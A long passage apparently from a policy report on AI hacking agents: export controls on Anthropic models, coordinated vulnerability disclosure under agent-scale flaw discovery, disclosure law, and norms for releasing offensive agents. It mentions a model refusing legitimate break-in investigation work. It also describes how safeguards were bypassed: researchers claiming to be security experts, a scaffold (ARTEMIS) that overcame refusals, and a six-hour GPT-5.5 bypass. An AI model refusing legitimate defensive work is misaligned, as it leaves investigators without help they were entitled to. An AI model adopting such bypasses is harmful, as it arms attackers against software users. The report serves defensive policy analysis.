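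Capability alone does not easily explain how the order ended, because the underlying model was as capable on 30 June as on 12 June. By 30 June, Anthropic had changed the safeguards and made promises, and the government had decided whom it trusted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first because only approved organisations could use it.

Acting too late is also less of a worry with a hosted model than with published weights. Anthropic cut off every user within about five hours of receiving the letter. It couldn't take back exploits people had already obtained or answers they had collected to train their own models, but attackers need time to gather large numbers of either.

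Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the capability-based approach because it is easier to administer. To judge incremental risk, officials need to know what models worldwide can do. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that could make some of these judgements routine. The scale would rate a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

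### What it cost defenders, and whether it slowed attackers

The first to lose access were defenders, the Glasswing partners who had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. The approved American organisations among them waited two weeks to get it back. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. It's hard to say how many flaws went unrepaired for longer as a result, since the partners could still use weaker models.

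The stricter classifier is a more lasting problem. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris points out that it interrupts routine coding and debugging, which are the daily work of defence. Organisations that will never qualify for Mythos suffer most, because they must rely on Fable 5 and get a weaker model whenever the classifier misclassifies a repair as an attack. Neither she nor Anthropic says how often this happens.

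Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers also learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised it as available across borders. Japan's Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Such models can't be built overnight, so the order is a better explanation for how they were advertised than for why they were built. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that such a ban bars most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since the order didn't apply to foreign-born staff who had become citizens or permanent residents.

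There is little evidence of how the order affected attackers. Moussouris says that they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, but she offers no data. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine. This suggests that attackers had substitutes for simple jobs, though perhaps not for the hardest ones. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days, so few criminals can have come to rely on it. Even if the order stopped someone, an 18-day interruption so soon after the launch would barely show in any count of attacks.

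## Does coordinated disclosure still work when agents find the flaws?

Export controls govern who can obtain a hacking tool, while coordinated disclosure covers the flaws people find with any tool. If an agent finds a flaw in a hotel's own booking code, the tester tells the hotel, which fixes it. But if the flaw is in a component that thousands of other websites use, the component's maintainers need to know too, preferably before an attacker finds it. Agents now find such flaws faster than maintainers can fix them, and Google and Anthropic have responded by shortening the time they will keep a flaw secret.

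### The procedure

Two voluntary international standards describe the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advice to users, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work of checking and fixing. Neither sets a deadline. A typical case runs as follows:

1. The finder writes privately to the vendor, or to the maintainers of an open-source project, and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
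2. The vendor acknowledges the report.
3. The vendor reproduces the flaw, judges how severe it is and checks whether other products have it.
4. The vendor writes, tests and releases a patch.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory, usually with a number from the public CVE catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The finder publishes the technical details then or somewhat later.

If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which finds the right contacts and brings vendors together when several share a flaw. By default, it publishes the flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists.

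Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch. If the vendor patched on day 47, for example, the details came out on day 77.

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced a simpler rule on 13 November 2026, under which Project Zero publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, regardless of when the vendor patches it. A vendor that patches on day 47 now gets 13 more days of secrecy than before, while one that patches on day 83 gets 23 fewer. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team also dropped its grace period because it now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one. It still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are already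 using or that are already public, for vendors who ask for publication, and occasionally for hardware.

In most countries no general law requires a finder to report a flaw or a vendor to fix it by a certain date. Coordinated disclosure survives because both sides usually do better by following it. The vendor gets time to prepare, and the finder gets credit, sometimes a reward, and a vendor that will respond to future reports. The publication deadline gives the finder bargaining power, because the details will come out even if the vendor stalls. Researchers also deal with the same vendors for years, so a bad reputation hurts either side.

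### More reports than maintainers can fix

Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one automated run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Each flaw could let a user with limited access to a machine gain higher privileges. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw.

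Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on disclosure. It uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search open-source software for flaws, and keeps a public count of what happens to the ones they find.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
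| Reported to maintainers, by all routes | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because they had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that "confirmed" includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Results also vary by project, and most of Mythos Preview's findings in the curl library were false alarms.

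Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. That share could still rise, because some of the reports were recent. The backlog is larger than the table shows, because Anthropic and its partners have confirmed many more bugs that they haven't had the capacity to report.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without having the outside firms check them, and warns that these may contain false positives. Some maintainers prefer this. While Anthropic was validating its first Firefox bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and a Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk. Mozilla employs security staff who can sort through bulk reports, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

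Volunteer maintainers can spend hours ruling out a false report that took the sender almost no effort. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes maintainers sorting real flaws from "plausible-sounding false positives". The security company's programme with OpenAI found hundreds of bugs in its first week and produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings first to spare maintainers some of the sorting.

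### The AI companies' deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the 90-day deadline: models can now help write fixes, and different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The company's new deadlines apply to reports sent on or after 1 January 2027.

| Policy | Deadline for publication | If attackers are using the flaw | Technical details after a patch |
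|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | 7 days | At the same deadline |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | 7 days | At the same deadline |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | After 45 days |
| Anthropic, reports from 2027 | 30 days if high or critical severity, otherwise 45 | 7 days | After 30 days |
| OpenAI | None fixed | May publish without consent | No fixed wait |

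Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator. It will agree to longer timetables for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws in a shared technical specification. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which deadline applies to those findings.

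OpenAI relies more on agreement with vendors. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), an engineer reviews every automated finding, and the company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent if the vendor is unresponsive or hasn't acted with "appropriate diligence". This is easier on overworked maintainers, but there is no fixed deadline to discourage a vendor from stalling.

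A fixed deadline also puts less pressure on maintainers if the finder lets it pass. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck noted that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day deadline unpublished, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Five months later Anthropic was still holding unpublished reports of serious flaws past their deadline, and gave the maintainers another 30 days before it would publish.

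### A thousand reports at once

A finder might hesitate to publish on time if maintainers can't fix all the reported flaws by then. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 confirmed reports at once to a group of open-source projects whose maintainers can fix 150 a month in total.

| Day | Fixed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 | 850 |
| 45 | 225 | 775 |
| 60 | 300 | 700 |
| 90 | 450 | 550 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 0 |

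Publishing the remaining 550 flaws on day 90 would reveal them to attackers before patches exist. The threat of publication is useful against a stalling vendor, but these maintainers are already working as fast as they can. Publication might still bring in volunteers or money, and some users could protect themselves by turning off the vulnerable feature.

Fixing the most serious flaws first helps a good deal. If 200 of the flaws are serious, maintainers would finish those on day 40. 50 would still be open at Anthropic's 30-day deadline, but a 14-day extension would cover them. Only 25 of the other 800 would be fixed by day 45. Silvanovich argues against setting deadlines by severity, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That's true, but severity does affect how much harm they can do, so maintainers should still fix the serious flaws first.

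The operator could instead send 150 reports a month, much as Anthropic paces large batches. Maintainers could then fix every flaw within 30 days of hearing about it, but the last batch would arrive on day 180 and the work would still end on day 200. Pacing spares maintainers a daunting number of reports at once, and it makes the deadline look achievable because the clock starts at each report, but it doesn't shorten the time users are exposed.

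The only real solution is to fix more than 150 flaws a month. If the operator attached good draft patches and this doubled the maintainers' pace, 100 flaws would still be open on day 90. Anthropic includes a candidate patch where it can, but someone who knows the project still has to check that the patch doesn't break anything.

### Should deadlines be shorter or longer?

When a flaw has no patch, the argument for a short deadline depends on how soon someone else will find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, others would find about three of the 550 open flaws in the month after day 90, whereas publication would reveal all 550 to everyone. If agents had raised the rate to 10% a month, others would find 55, and at 50% a month they would find 275.

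On those numbers, waiting to publish seems better, at least when maintainers are already working as fast as they can. But the comparison leaves out some benefits of publishing. An attacker who finds a flaw secretly may use it for months before anyone notices, while a published warning lets users act. The prospect of publication may also make slow vendors hurry. The right deadline depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery, which Anthropic says is rising but does not give.

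A released patch creates a different problem, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out from the changed lines what was wrong, and attack people who haven't updated. This used to take skill and time. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* describes it as the kind of mechanical analysis that AI models excel at. Silvanovich now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable but imperfect model.

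If she is right, withholding the details after a patch protects few people and may lead users to think they can safely update later. Anthropic still waits 30 days to give users time to install the fix. The wait may delay attackers who lack a capable model or don't want to pay for the analysis, but Anthropic's own account of what models can do suggests that this group is shrinking. Writing patches faster only helps people who install them, so vendors also need to deliver updates faster.

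Coordinated disclosure is harder for open-source projects because they often develop fixes in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit, which makes the usual period of secrecy less effective. Even a notice without technical details might be a clue. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about Project Zero's decision to name the vendor, product and deadline within a week of each report. An attacker who reads that Apple's image software has several unfixed flaws knows where to point an agent, although image software was already an obvious target.

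Project Zero's records suggest that vendors will find it difficult to meet a 30-day deadline. By 3 November 2026, *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 of that year's reports as closed. Vendors had closed 19 of these within 30 days, 36 within 60 and 54 within 90. Another six had passed the deadline unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Vendors can probably work faster, since they had little reason to finish in 30 days when they had 90. But the figures for closed reports exclude slow cases that are still open, which makes vendors look quicker than they are.

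Vendors told Project Zero that if it shortened the disclosure period suddenly, they might fix the bugs with the tightest deadlines ahead of more dangerous ones, or decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. The team is therefore shortening it in stages. This is a sensible compromise for large companies, which can hire people and rebuild their update systems by 2028. It's less clear how a volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere could do the same.

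### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws that AI systems find, under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury Department runs it with the Pentagon and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle staff validate incoming reports, merge duplicates and pass the reports on through VINCE, the Carnegie Mellon platform that CISA already uses for disclosure. People with ordinary reports still use VINCE directly.

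Officials quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* also promised to stop participants from duplicating each other's scans for flaws. They said engineers from government and industry would help decide which flaws to fix first, and then help fix them.

Moussouris, who had criticised the export controls on Fable 5, examined in her response, "All that Glitters is Not Patched", whether the clearinghouse would fix the process gaps that recent incidents had exposed. Anthropic's figures give some support to her emphasis on patching. The company had already removed many duplicates from its count of 5,087 reports, yet maintainers had patched only 629. Gold Eagle's engineers could therefore prove more useful than its database.

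The database is also a risk, because anyone who broke into it would get a list of unfixed flaws in important software. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute reports without leaks. The Pentagon's involvement may also worry foreign vendors, because the US military attacks computer systems and could use unfixed flaws to do so.

Gold Eagle also relied on a law that was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits companies' liability for sharing information, which is partly why they share it. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Lawyers at Wiley advised companies to check whether it covered what they planned to share, and suggested contracts as a possible substitute.

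### Legal duties in the EU and China

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report flaws, but only those under attack. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

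The duty arises when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. An authorised agent that breaks into a client's network with a new exploit therefore doesn't trigger it, and neither does a list of 1,000 flaws that nobody has exploited.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, also cover flaws that nobody has exploited. Suppliers of network products must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules encourage independent finders to report to the ministry but don't require it. Finders generally may not publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix, and they may not share an unpublished flaw with any foreign organisation or person except the product's supplier.

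A Chinese vendor whose agent found 1,000 flaws in its own products would therefore have two days to report them all to the government, long before it could fix them. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, in a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, found that the ministry shares such reports with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking abroad. When the European law was still a draft, security experts similarly warned that a government that learns of an unpatched flaw could exploit it or have it stolen. The EU's narrower trigger limits this risk because manufacturers only have to report flaws that attackers already have.

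China's ban on telling foreigners about flaws could also affect hosted agents. If a tester in Shanghai uses an agent on an American company's servers, that company may receive details of a flaw when the tester does. It is unclear whether this breaks the rule, but a cautious tester would choose a Chinese model or one running on a local machine.

### When many operators find the same flaw

The security companies Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026. Calif found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz reported it along with a second flaw. PHP's maintainers, Calif, Wiz and companies such as Cloudflare spent two months preparing fixes and protections before disclosure. OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan for future cases, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw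 first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

The case went well, with two professional finders willing to cooperate. Moussouris compared it to Dan Kaminsky's DNS bug of 2008, when competing vendors secretly prepared a fix for the internet's address system. But if thousands of operators run the same agent, one of them may not know about the agreement or may not care.

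When two operators find the same flaw, their disclosure deadlines can conflict, and the earlier deadline determines when the details come out. Suppose one operator reports a flaw on 1 March with a 90-day deadline, which ends on 30 May. Another reports the same flaw on 20 March and allows 30 days. Unless the second operator agrees to wait, the details come out on 19 April, and the maintainers have 41 fewer days to fix the flaw.

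Neither the EU nor China places a general duty on an agent's operator to report flaws. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product to tell the component's maintainer. That rule is reasonable for one manufacturer, but if 200 manufacturers run the same agent on products that share a component, the maintainer could get 200 reports of the same flaw.

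The provider of a hosted agent could prevent this, because it can see when several customers have found the same flaw and could send a single report. But the findings may be confidential. Anthropic changed its terms in May 2026 to let its Glasswing partners share what they found, after pressure from legislators and others. Representative Josh Gottheimer had argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" (Quartz, 2026). If an agent runs on the operator's own machine, no provider can compare the findings.

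Anthropic's public ledger is only a partial solution. Before reporting a flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the exact text of its report, so that it can later prove what it knew and when. Any difference in the text changes the hash, and the text includes Anthropic's own reference number. Two finders who describe the same flaw would therefore get different hashes, and couldn't use them to discover the overlap without showing their reports to each other or to a coordinator.

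Until such matching is routine, the safest rule is for whoever confirms a flaw to report it, and for the vendor or a coordinator to merge the duplicates. An extra report takes some of the maintainer's time, but if every operator assumes that another has reported the flaw, the maintainer may never hear of it. Testers often owe their clients confidentiality, so they need permission to report what they find. The hotel chain could give this in advance by adding a line to its letter of authorisation that lets the tester report flaws in other companies' software.

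## Can disclosure norms guide the release of the agent itself?

A tester whose agent finds a flaw can report it to the software's maintainers, but someone about to publish the agent has nobody equivalent to warn, because the danger is the agent's general ability to break into systems. Researchers have still borrowed from coordinated disclosure, mostly by holding back part of what they built. Coordinated disclosure works well for the particular flaws an agent finds and fairly well for faults in its underlying model, but poorly for that general ability.

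### A flaw and a capability

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the secret concerns one flaw, that somebody can fix it, and that the fix ends the danger. An exploit for a single program usually meets all three conditions. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, explain that the exploit's author can warn the vendor and keep the exploit private until a patch is out, or until users have installed it. They consider this practically infeasible for an agent, which has a general goal and a set of tools instead of a particular target. They compare building an agent to teaching students penetration testing.

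Suppose the company behind Ferret, the imaginary agent from the discussion of export controls, runs it on 200 open-source projects before release. Ferret finds 400 flaws, the company reports them all, and the maintainers fix every one. The company has followed the norm perfectly, but on the day of release a criminal uses Ferret to find more flaws in another project, or in a hotel's private booking code that the company could never have tested.

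The owners of that other software could fix their own flaws, but the company can't tell them what to fix until somebody has run Ferret on their code. Nobody can patch Ferret's ability to find flaws, either. The company could make Ferret refuse certain targets, but if it has published the code, an operator can remove that restriction.

A published scaffold's safeguards can also fail when someone connects it to a stronger model. Happe, Cito and Wachter imagine a developer whose safeguards work at publication but fail against a later model, although the developer has changed nothing and could not have foreseen the failure. They report that the success rate of Cochise, the open scaffold described earlier, rose 16- to 25-fold with the models released around November 2025.

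The analogy holds better for timing. A vendor that hears about a flaw early can prepare before attackers learn of it, and defenders who get an agent early can fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a similar agent. Anthropic gave this reason for Project Glasswing, saying such capabilities would soon spread. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) proposes a formal scheme in which developers measure the hacking ability of each version of an agent and assign that version to a release tier. Offensive agents would work only in audited environments, and the public would get the resulting patches and tests, along with agents trained only for defence.

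A vendor's head start on a flaw can end safely once users have the patch. Defenders' head start with an agent ends when somebody else builds a comparable one, and the releaser doesn't control that date. The benefit depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then, which may be few if maintainers already have a backlog.

### What researchers have published

For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built a set of 40 hacking exercises and an agent to attempt them, and published all the code and data. They compared the agent to Metasploit and argued that restrictions could do more harm than good, since criminals can buy equivalent tools on black markets and law-abiding testers can't. They also wanted to give governments evidence and let other scientists check the results. Agents were weak at the time, and without hints none solved an exercise that had taken the fastest human team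 more than 11 minutes.

*Cybench* adds that similar agents were already public, so one more would add little risk. That may be true of each release on its own, but if everyone in the field reasons this way, no one will ever find a reason to stop releasing agents. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of agents on mobile applications, cites *Cybench*'s reasoning about the risks and follows its decision to release, although agents can now do far more than they could in 2024.

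Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) were more cautious in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Their agent used GPT-4 to attack 15 publicly known flaws. Given the public description of each flaw and five attempts, it exploited 87% of them, compared with 7% without the descriptions. They withheld the prompt for ethical reasons but offered it on request. An earlier paper from the same group, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), also leaves out the detailed steps, and the researchers told OpenAI about their findings before publishing it.

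Withholding the prompt probably did little to delay anyone who wanted to build a similar agent. The agent was 91 lines of code on a public framework, and the prompt was 1,056 tokens long, roughly a page or two of text. The agent did depend on GPT-4, since none of the nine other models that Fang and colleagues tried could exploit a single flaw, but GPT-4 was already on sale.

A more elaborate scaffold may be worth withholding. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) put a very small model into a pipeline with handmade attack examples, pattern detection and automatic checking. The pipeline found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. Without the handmade parts, the same model couldn't trigger any of the nine, though it pointed to the right line of code for two. Keeping such a pipeline secret could slow someone who has only a small model,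 but someone with a frontier model may not need the pipeline.

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long withholding an agent delays outsiders from reproducing it. That would require knowing when outsiders first reproduced each withheld agent, and criminals who succeed have no reason to announce it.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated) examines 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced offensive agents. It excludes benchmarks such as Cybench.

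| What the paper did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed attack prompts but did not publish the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld or restricted the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Secrecy in this field is therefore rarely an explicit safety measure. Of the papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 44% of the others. Most of these agents automate known attacks, and only one of the 54 papers reported a new software flaw, so the usual duty to warn a vendor rarely arose.

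Several recent benchmarks publish the testing software but hold back specific dangerous outputs. MobileCybench found 23 new flaws and reported them all to maintainers. It published everything needed to run the benchmark except the agents' exploits, their run logs and the flaws still awaiting fixes, which it will add as the fixes ship. *ExploitGym* (2026) promises to withhold material about any new flaw until a patch exists or 90 days have passed. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tested ordinary coding agents as penetration testers and found no new flaws. It published a few redacted records and kept the full logs private to avoid handing out a collection of attack code. The first two follow the disclosure norm closely, because they withhold material about particular flaws that somebody can fix.

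Other researchers restrict the agent itself. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) limits its code and exploits to authorised, trusted people. *PentestChain* (2026) also restricts access to its code, and its agent checks the target against a list of permitted addresses before it starts. This prevents accidents, but anyone who can edit the code can presumably change the list. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to defences, publishes the whole defensive side and describes the attacking program only in outline. Its researchers are also preparing a version of the malware generator with the weapon parts removed instead of switched off, so a user would have to write those parts, which is harder than changing a setting.

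Opinions on releasing these agents have shifted as the agents have improved. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), Happe and Cito published Cochise's code and all its raw logs, citing a consensus among security researchers that open tools make everyone safer. A year later, with Wachter, they advised developers of models with offensive abilities to keep the weights private and check their customers' identities. They also asked tool-makers to publish a safety review listing what the scaffold can't be relied on to refuse.

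They still favour open-weight models for defenders, and give a good example. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent, its preferred Anthropic model refused to help because of its cyber safeguards. The company finished the investigation with an open-weight model.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, went further and made publication a condition of a contest. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams built systems that find flaws in open-source software, prove each flaw with an input that triggers it, then write and test a patch. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system, the finalists had to open-source their work, and all seven did.

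These systems are easier to justify publishing than a purely offensive agent, because they give overworked maintainers a tested fix along with each flaw. An attacker could still use the part that finds flaws without the part that repairs them.

More than half a year after the contest, however, hardly anyone outside the original teams could use the systems. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that all seven teams had built for the contest's cloud platform, which the organisers had since shut down. ATLANTIS needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage, and couldn't work on a new project without its old environment. Four teams had added a local version or instructions for running one. In *SoK*, a study of the whole contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) likewise concluded that joining the techniques into a reliable system was harder than inventing them.

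Chin and colleagues then built a common platform that runs on ordinary machines and moved ATLANTIS onto it. ATLANTIS found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them severe, in eight projects.

This is some of the best available evidence on how fast capabilities spread, and it comes from code that was openly released. The code's complexity delayed copying for months, both for the maintainers DARPA wanted to help and for any attackers. A determined attacker might have ported it sooner and kept quiet. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the same work would probably take less time now. Releasing code doesn't give defenders a head start if they can't run it.

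### Reporting a fault in a model

Coordinated disclosure suits safeguard bypasses better than capabilities, because the model's provider can do something about a bypass. Anthropic, for example, trained a new classifier after the bypass report of June 2026. Disclosure suits faults in a scaffold even better, because the scaffold's maintainers can change the code. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes ways for attacks to spread between agents built on several frameworks. The maintainers were told first, and the paper withheld the frameworks' names and the attack scripts until fixes were ready or an agreed date had passed.

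Researchers who build testing agents seldom report bypasses. Nine of the 54 papers in Happe and Cito's audit used one, and none mentioned telling the provider, although three had warned providers about dangerous capabilities. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers now see bypasses as an ordinary by-product of the work. They call for a common practice that gives providers time to respond before a new technique becomes widely known.

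It isn't always clear what there is to report. When models refused some of Cybench's exercises, the researchers told them, more or less truthfully, that they were cybersecurity experts taking part in a security challenge. A provider that blocked such statements would also block honest testers, whereas a software patch doesn't usually remove anything legitimate users need.

A published scaffold can also contain a way around a model's refusals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested their agent ARTEMIS on a university network of about 8,000 machines, where it outperformed nine of ten professionals. Two other agents refused the job, but ARTEMIS, using the same models, never did. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to the scaffold and prompts. They published ARTEMIS to give defenders better open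 tools, but anyone who downloads it also gets whatever overcame the refusals.

Fixes for models are less final than software patches. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns from examples where to refuse, so it will always misclassify some requests. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked across many kinds of request. A provider can block a reported technique and then face a variation of it. If the model's weights are open, old copies stay in circulation even after a corrected version is released.

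The draft severity scale that Anthropic is developing with other companies rates bypasses from 0 to 4, with each step meant to be several times more serious than the last. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else could, but the same result today would rate 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

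Under the scale, a technique also counts as less serious while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, which is an argument for reporting privately. If no fix is likely soon, Anthropic may raise the rating. In that case, a publication deadline is hard to justify as a way to pressure the provider, though governments and customers may still need to know that a safeguard doesn't work.

### Who needs to know, and who protects the reporter?

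*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed extending disclosure to faults in machine-learning models that aren't ordinary security flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% still had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security.

A bypass that works on one model often works on others. Coordinated disclosure implies that every developer able to fix it should be told, but the finder usually has to tell each one separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, so someone who reports a shared fault to only one company may leave the others exposed. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

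Longpre and colleagues built a form with six required questions that lets a reporter send one report to several developers, coordinators and public databases of their choice. By default the system keeps no copy, so there is no central list of unfixed faults to steal. Several organisations have agreed to connect to it, but its effect on how quickly companies fix faults is unknown. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that recipients subscribe to labels instead of being chosen by the reporter. Meta, for instance, could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, whoever first received it.

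Open-weight models complicate disclosure because both the original developer and the companies that host copies may need to act. Telling more people makes a leak more likely, and some of them may have no fix to offer.

Under CNAS's proposal, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre would receive reports, reproduce each bypass, try it on other companies' models, rate the risk and authorise publication. This process could have settled some of the factual dispute over Fable 5 earlier. But a finder who needs official permission to publish could no longer pressure a stalling company by setting a publication deadline. The proposal also covers how information would be shared within the US government, but not how a foreign developer whose model has the same fault would hear about it.

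Finders also take a personal risk, since looking for bypasses can break a provider's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks AI companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established disclosure practices, and not to close their accounts. It argues that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, because it has a stake in the decision. The promise not to close accounts is harder to keep, since an attacker can also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues still described such protections as essential in 2026.

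### What a releaser can follow

| Part of the disclosure norm | Counterpart when somebody releases an agent |
|---|---|
| Report each flaw privately | Report every flaw the agent finds during development, and any bypass it relies on |
| Withhold details until a fix is available | Withhold exploits and logs that concern unfixed flaws |
| Give defenders time to prepare | Give them early access to a version they can actually run |
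| Tell whoever can fix the problem | Possible for faults in the model or scaffold, but nobody can fix the capability |
| Publish by a fixed deadline | None, because no repair is under way for a deadline to hurry |
| End the danger with a patch | None, because the agent can find new flaws in other software |

Without a deadline, the releaser needs another way to decide when to publish. One option is to wait until comparable agents are already public, but that requires someone else to release one first. Another is to wait until the maintainers of widely used software have run the agent and fixed the most serious flaws it finds. Happe, Cito and Wachter recommend evaluating a tool with at least two models, and one should probably be the strongest available. Even that evaluation can't cover next year's models, and by the time they arrive, the releaser can't take the code back.

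## When is a security test lawful, and how do countries differ?

The hotel chain's letter lets its tester attack a copy of the booking site for a week. It doesn't settle whether the tester was allowed to download the attack software, or what would happen to a stranger who found the same flaw without a letter. Most countries deal with these matters separately. Nearly all of them punish people who break into a computer without permission, and many also punish people who make or supply hacking tools for criminal use. Only a few have laws protecting a researcher who gets in without permission, does no harm and reports the flaw. (American export law borrows the idea of the owner's permission, but only to decide who can use a licence exception.)

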